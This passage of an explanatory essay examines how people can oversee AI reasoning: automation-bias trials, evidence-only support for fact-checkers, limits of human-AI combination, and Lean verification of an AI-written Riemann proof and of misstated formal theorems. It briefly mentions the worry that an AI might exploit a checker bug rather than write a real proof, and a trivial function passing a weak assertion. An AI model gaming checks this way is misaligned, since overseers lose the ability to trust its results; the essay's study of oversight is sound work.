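Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, so it can't show how much answering first helps. But answering first is not enough, since people given ordinary advice still switched to the wrong suggestion 56% of the time. Their first answers were right only 36% of the time, so many had little reason to prefer them. Ruth would be better placed, because trying the problem herself would probably make her think of repeated numbers before she read the AI's assertion.

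Another approach is to tell people which answers deserve a closer look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. In three cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other AI models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other physicians, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. Directing physicians' attention this way may be a good use of their time, but the other models did some of the judging for them. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green and the physician would get no warning.

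### Showing evidence and withholding the verdict

A pause gives people time to check an answer but doesn't make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. An AI that finds relevant evidence could save a reviewer much of the effort of checking and still leave the decision to them.

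The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues tested a division of labour between people and AI. The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among people working without help. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while the majority vote was right on 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

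The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only one clearly improved average individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed people the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without it. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

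People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, and they rejected fewer correct verdicts than people who saw only the evidence. When the AI was wrong, however, they did significantly worse than people without help.

With a majority vote among people who saw the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. It got about 167 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, compared with about 236 for the AI alone. All of the improvement came from the 280 sentences that people checked. About 125 of the remaining mistakes were on sentences that nobody checked because the AI was confident, so better help for reviewers could not have caught them.

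The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared with practice. By the last round, people who saw the evidence did no better than people without help, and those who saw the reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse. A company that tested its design only on new reviewers could therefore adopt one that makes experienced reviewers perform worse.

Combining people and AI may also help less on other kinds of work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the combination on a wider range of tasks and found that it improved on AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers could have added at most 8.9 percentage points.

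### Changing what people have to judge

Some reasoning is too long for anyone to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, so reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

Nobody has to read the proof, because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent program checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

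The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had run the code through Lean without errors, and several independent programs had accepted the proof. Two tools had confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that version. Their vetting was the part that depended on human understanding of the mathematics, because a computer can check that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement matches what people meant.

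The checking programs can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how discoveries of bugs in Lean and its checkers surged briefly in 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so without instructions. He responded by creating a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. This checker was among the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

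Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. This mistake would do limited harm, because no proof of a false statement would pass the check. A true statement that means less than people think is more dangerous, because a proof of it can pass.

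A related problem affects some of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did so. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves a lesser result from the same paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think a computer had checked the main claim.

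Reading the statement can itself be a lot of work. Mathlib already had the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but it lacks the definitions needed in many other subjects. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The statement of a theorem that classifies the building blocks of symmetry depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

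Juan has the same problem on a small scale. If he asked an AI to prove that his function satisfies the faulty assertion, a useless function that always reports False could pass with a valid proof, because the assertion tests nothing in that case. A machine could check the proof for him, but he would still have to understand what he wanted well enough to notice what the assertion leaves out, which is the skill he lacked.

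Most everyday reasoning has no such checker, partly because people don't state it precisely enough. Employers, for example, don't share a definition of a good job candidate the way mathematicians share one of a prime number. People also often reason by weighing evidence that doesn't prove their conclusion. A doctor can choose the more likely of two diagnoses for good reasons and still be wrong.

Even a precise argument depends on claims about the world that a proof assumes. A computer could confirm that, if the two groups of patients were alike in every other way, the trustee's heart drug prolongs life, but somebody would still have to notice that patients who died early could only be in one of the groups.

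An AI could at least show people such assumptions. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people became better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis when the AI split the work into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. If the trustee saw the assumption that the two groups were alike, she might ask how patients came to be in each group. But an AI that had overlooked the problem might not list that assumption.
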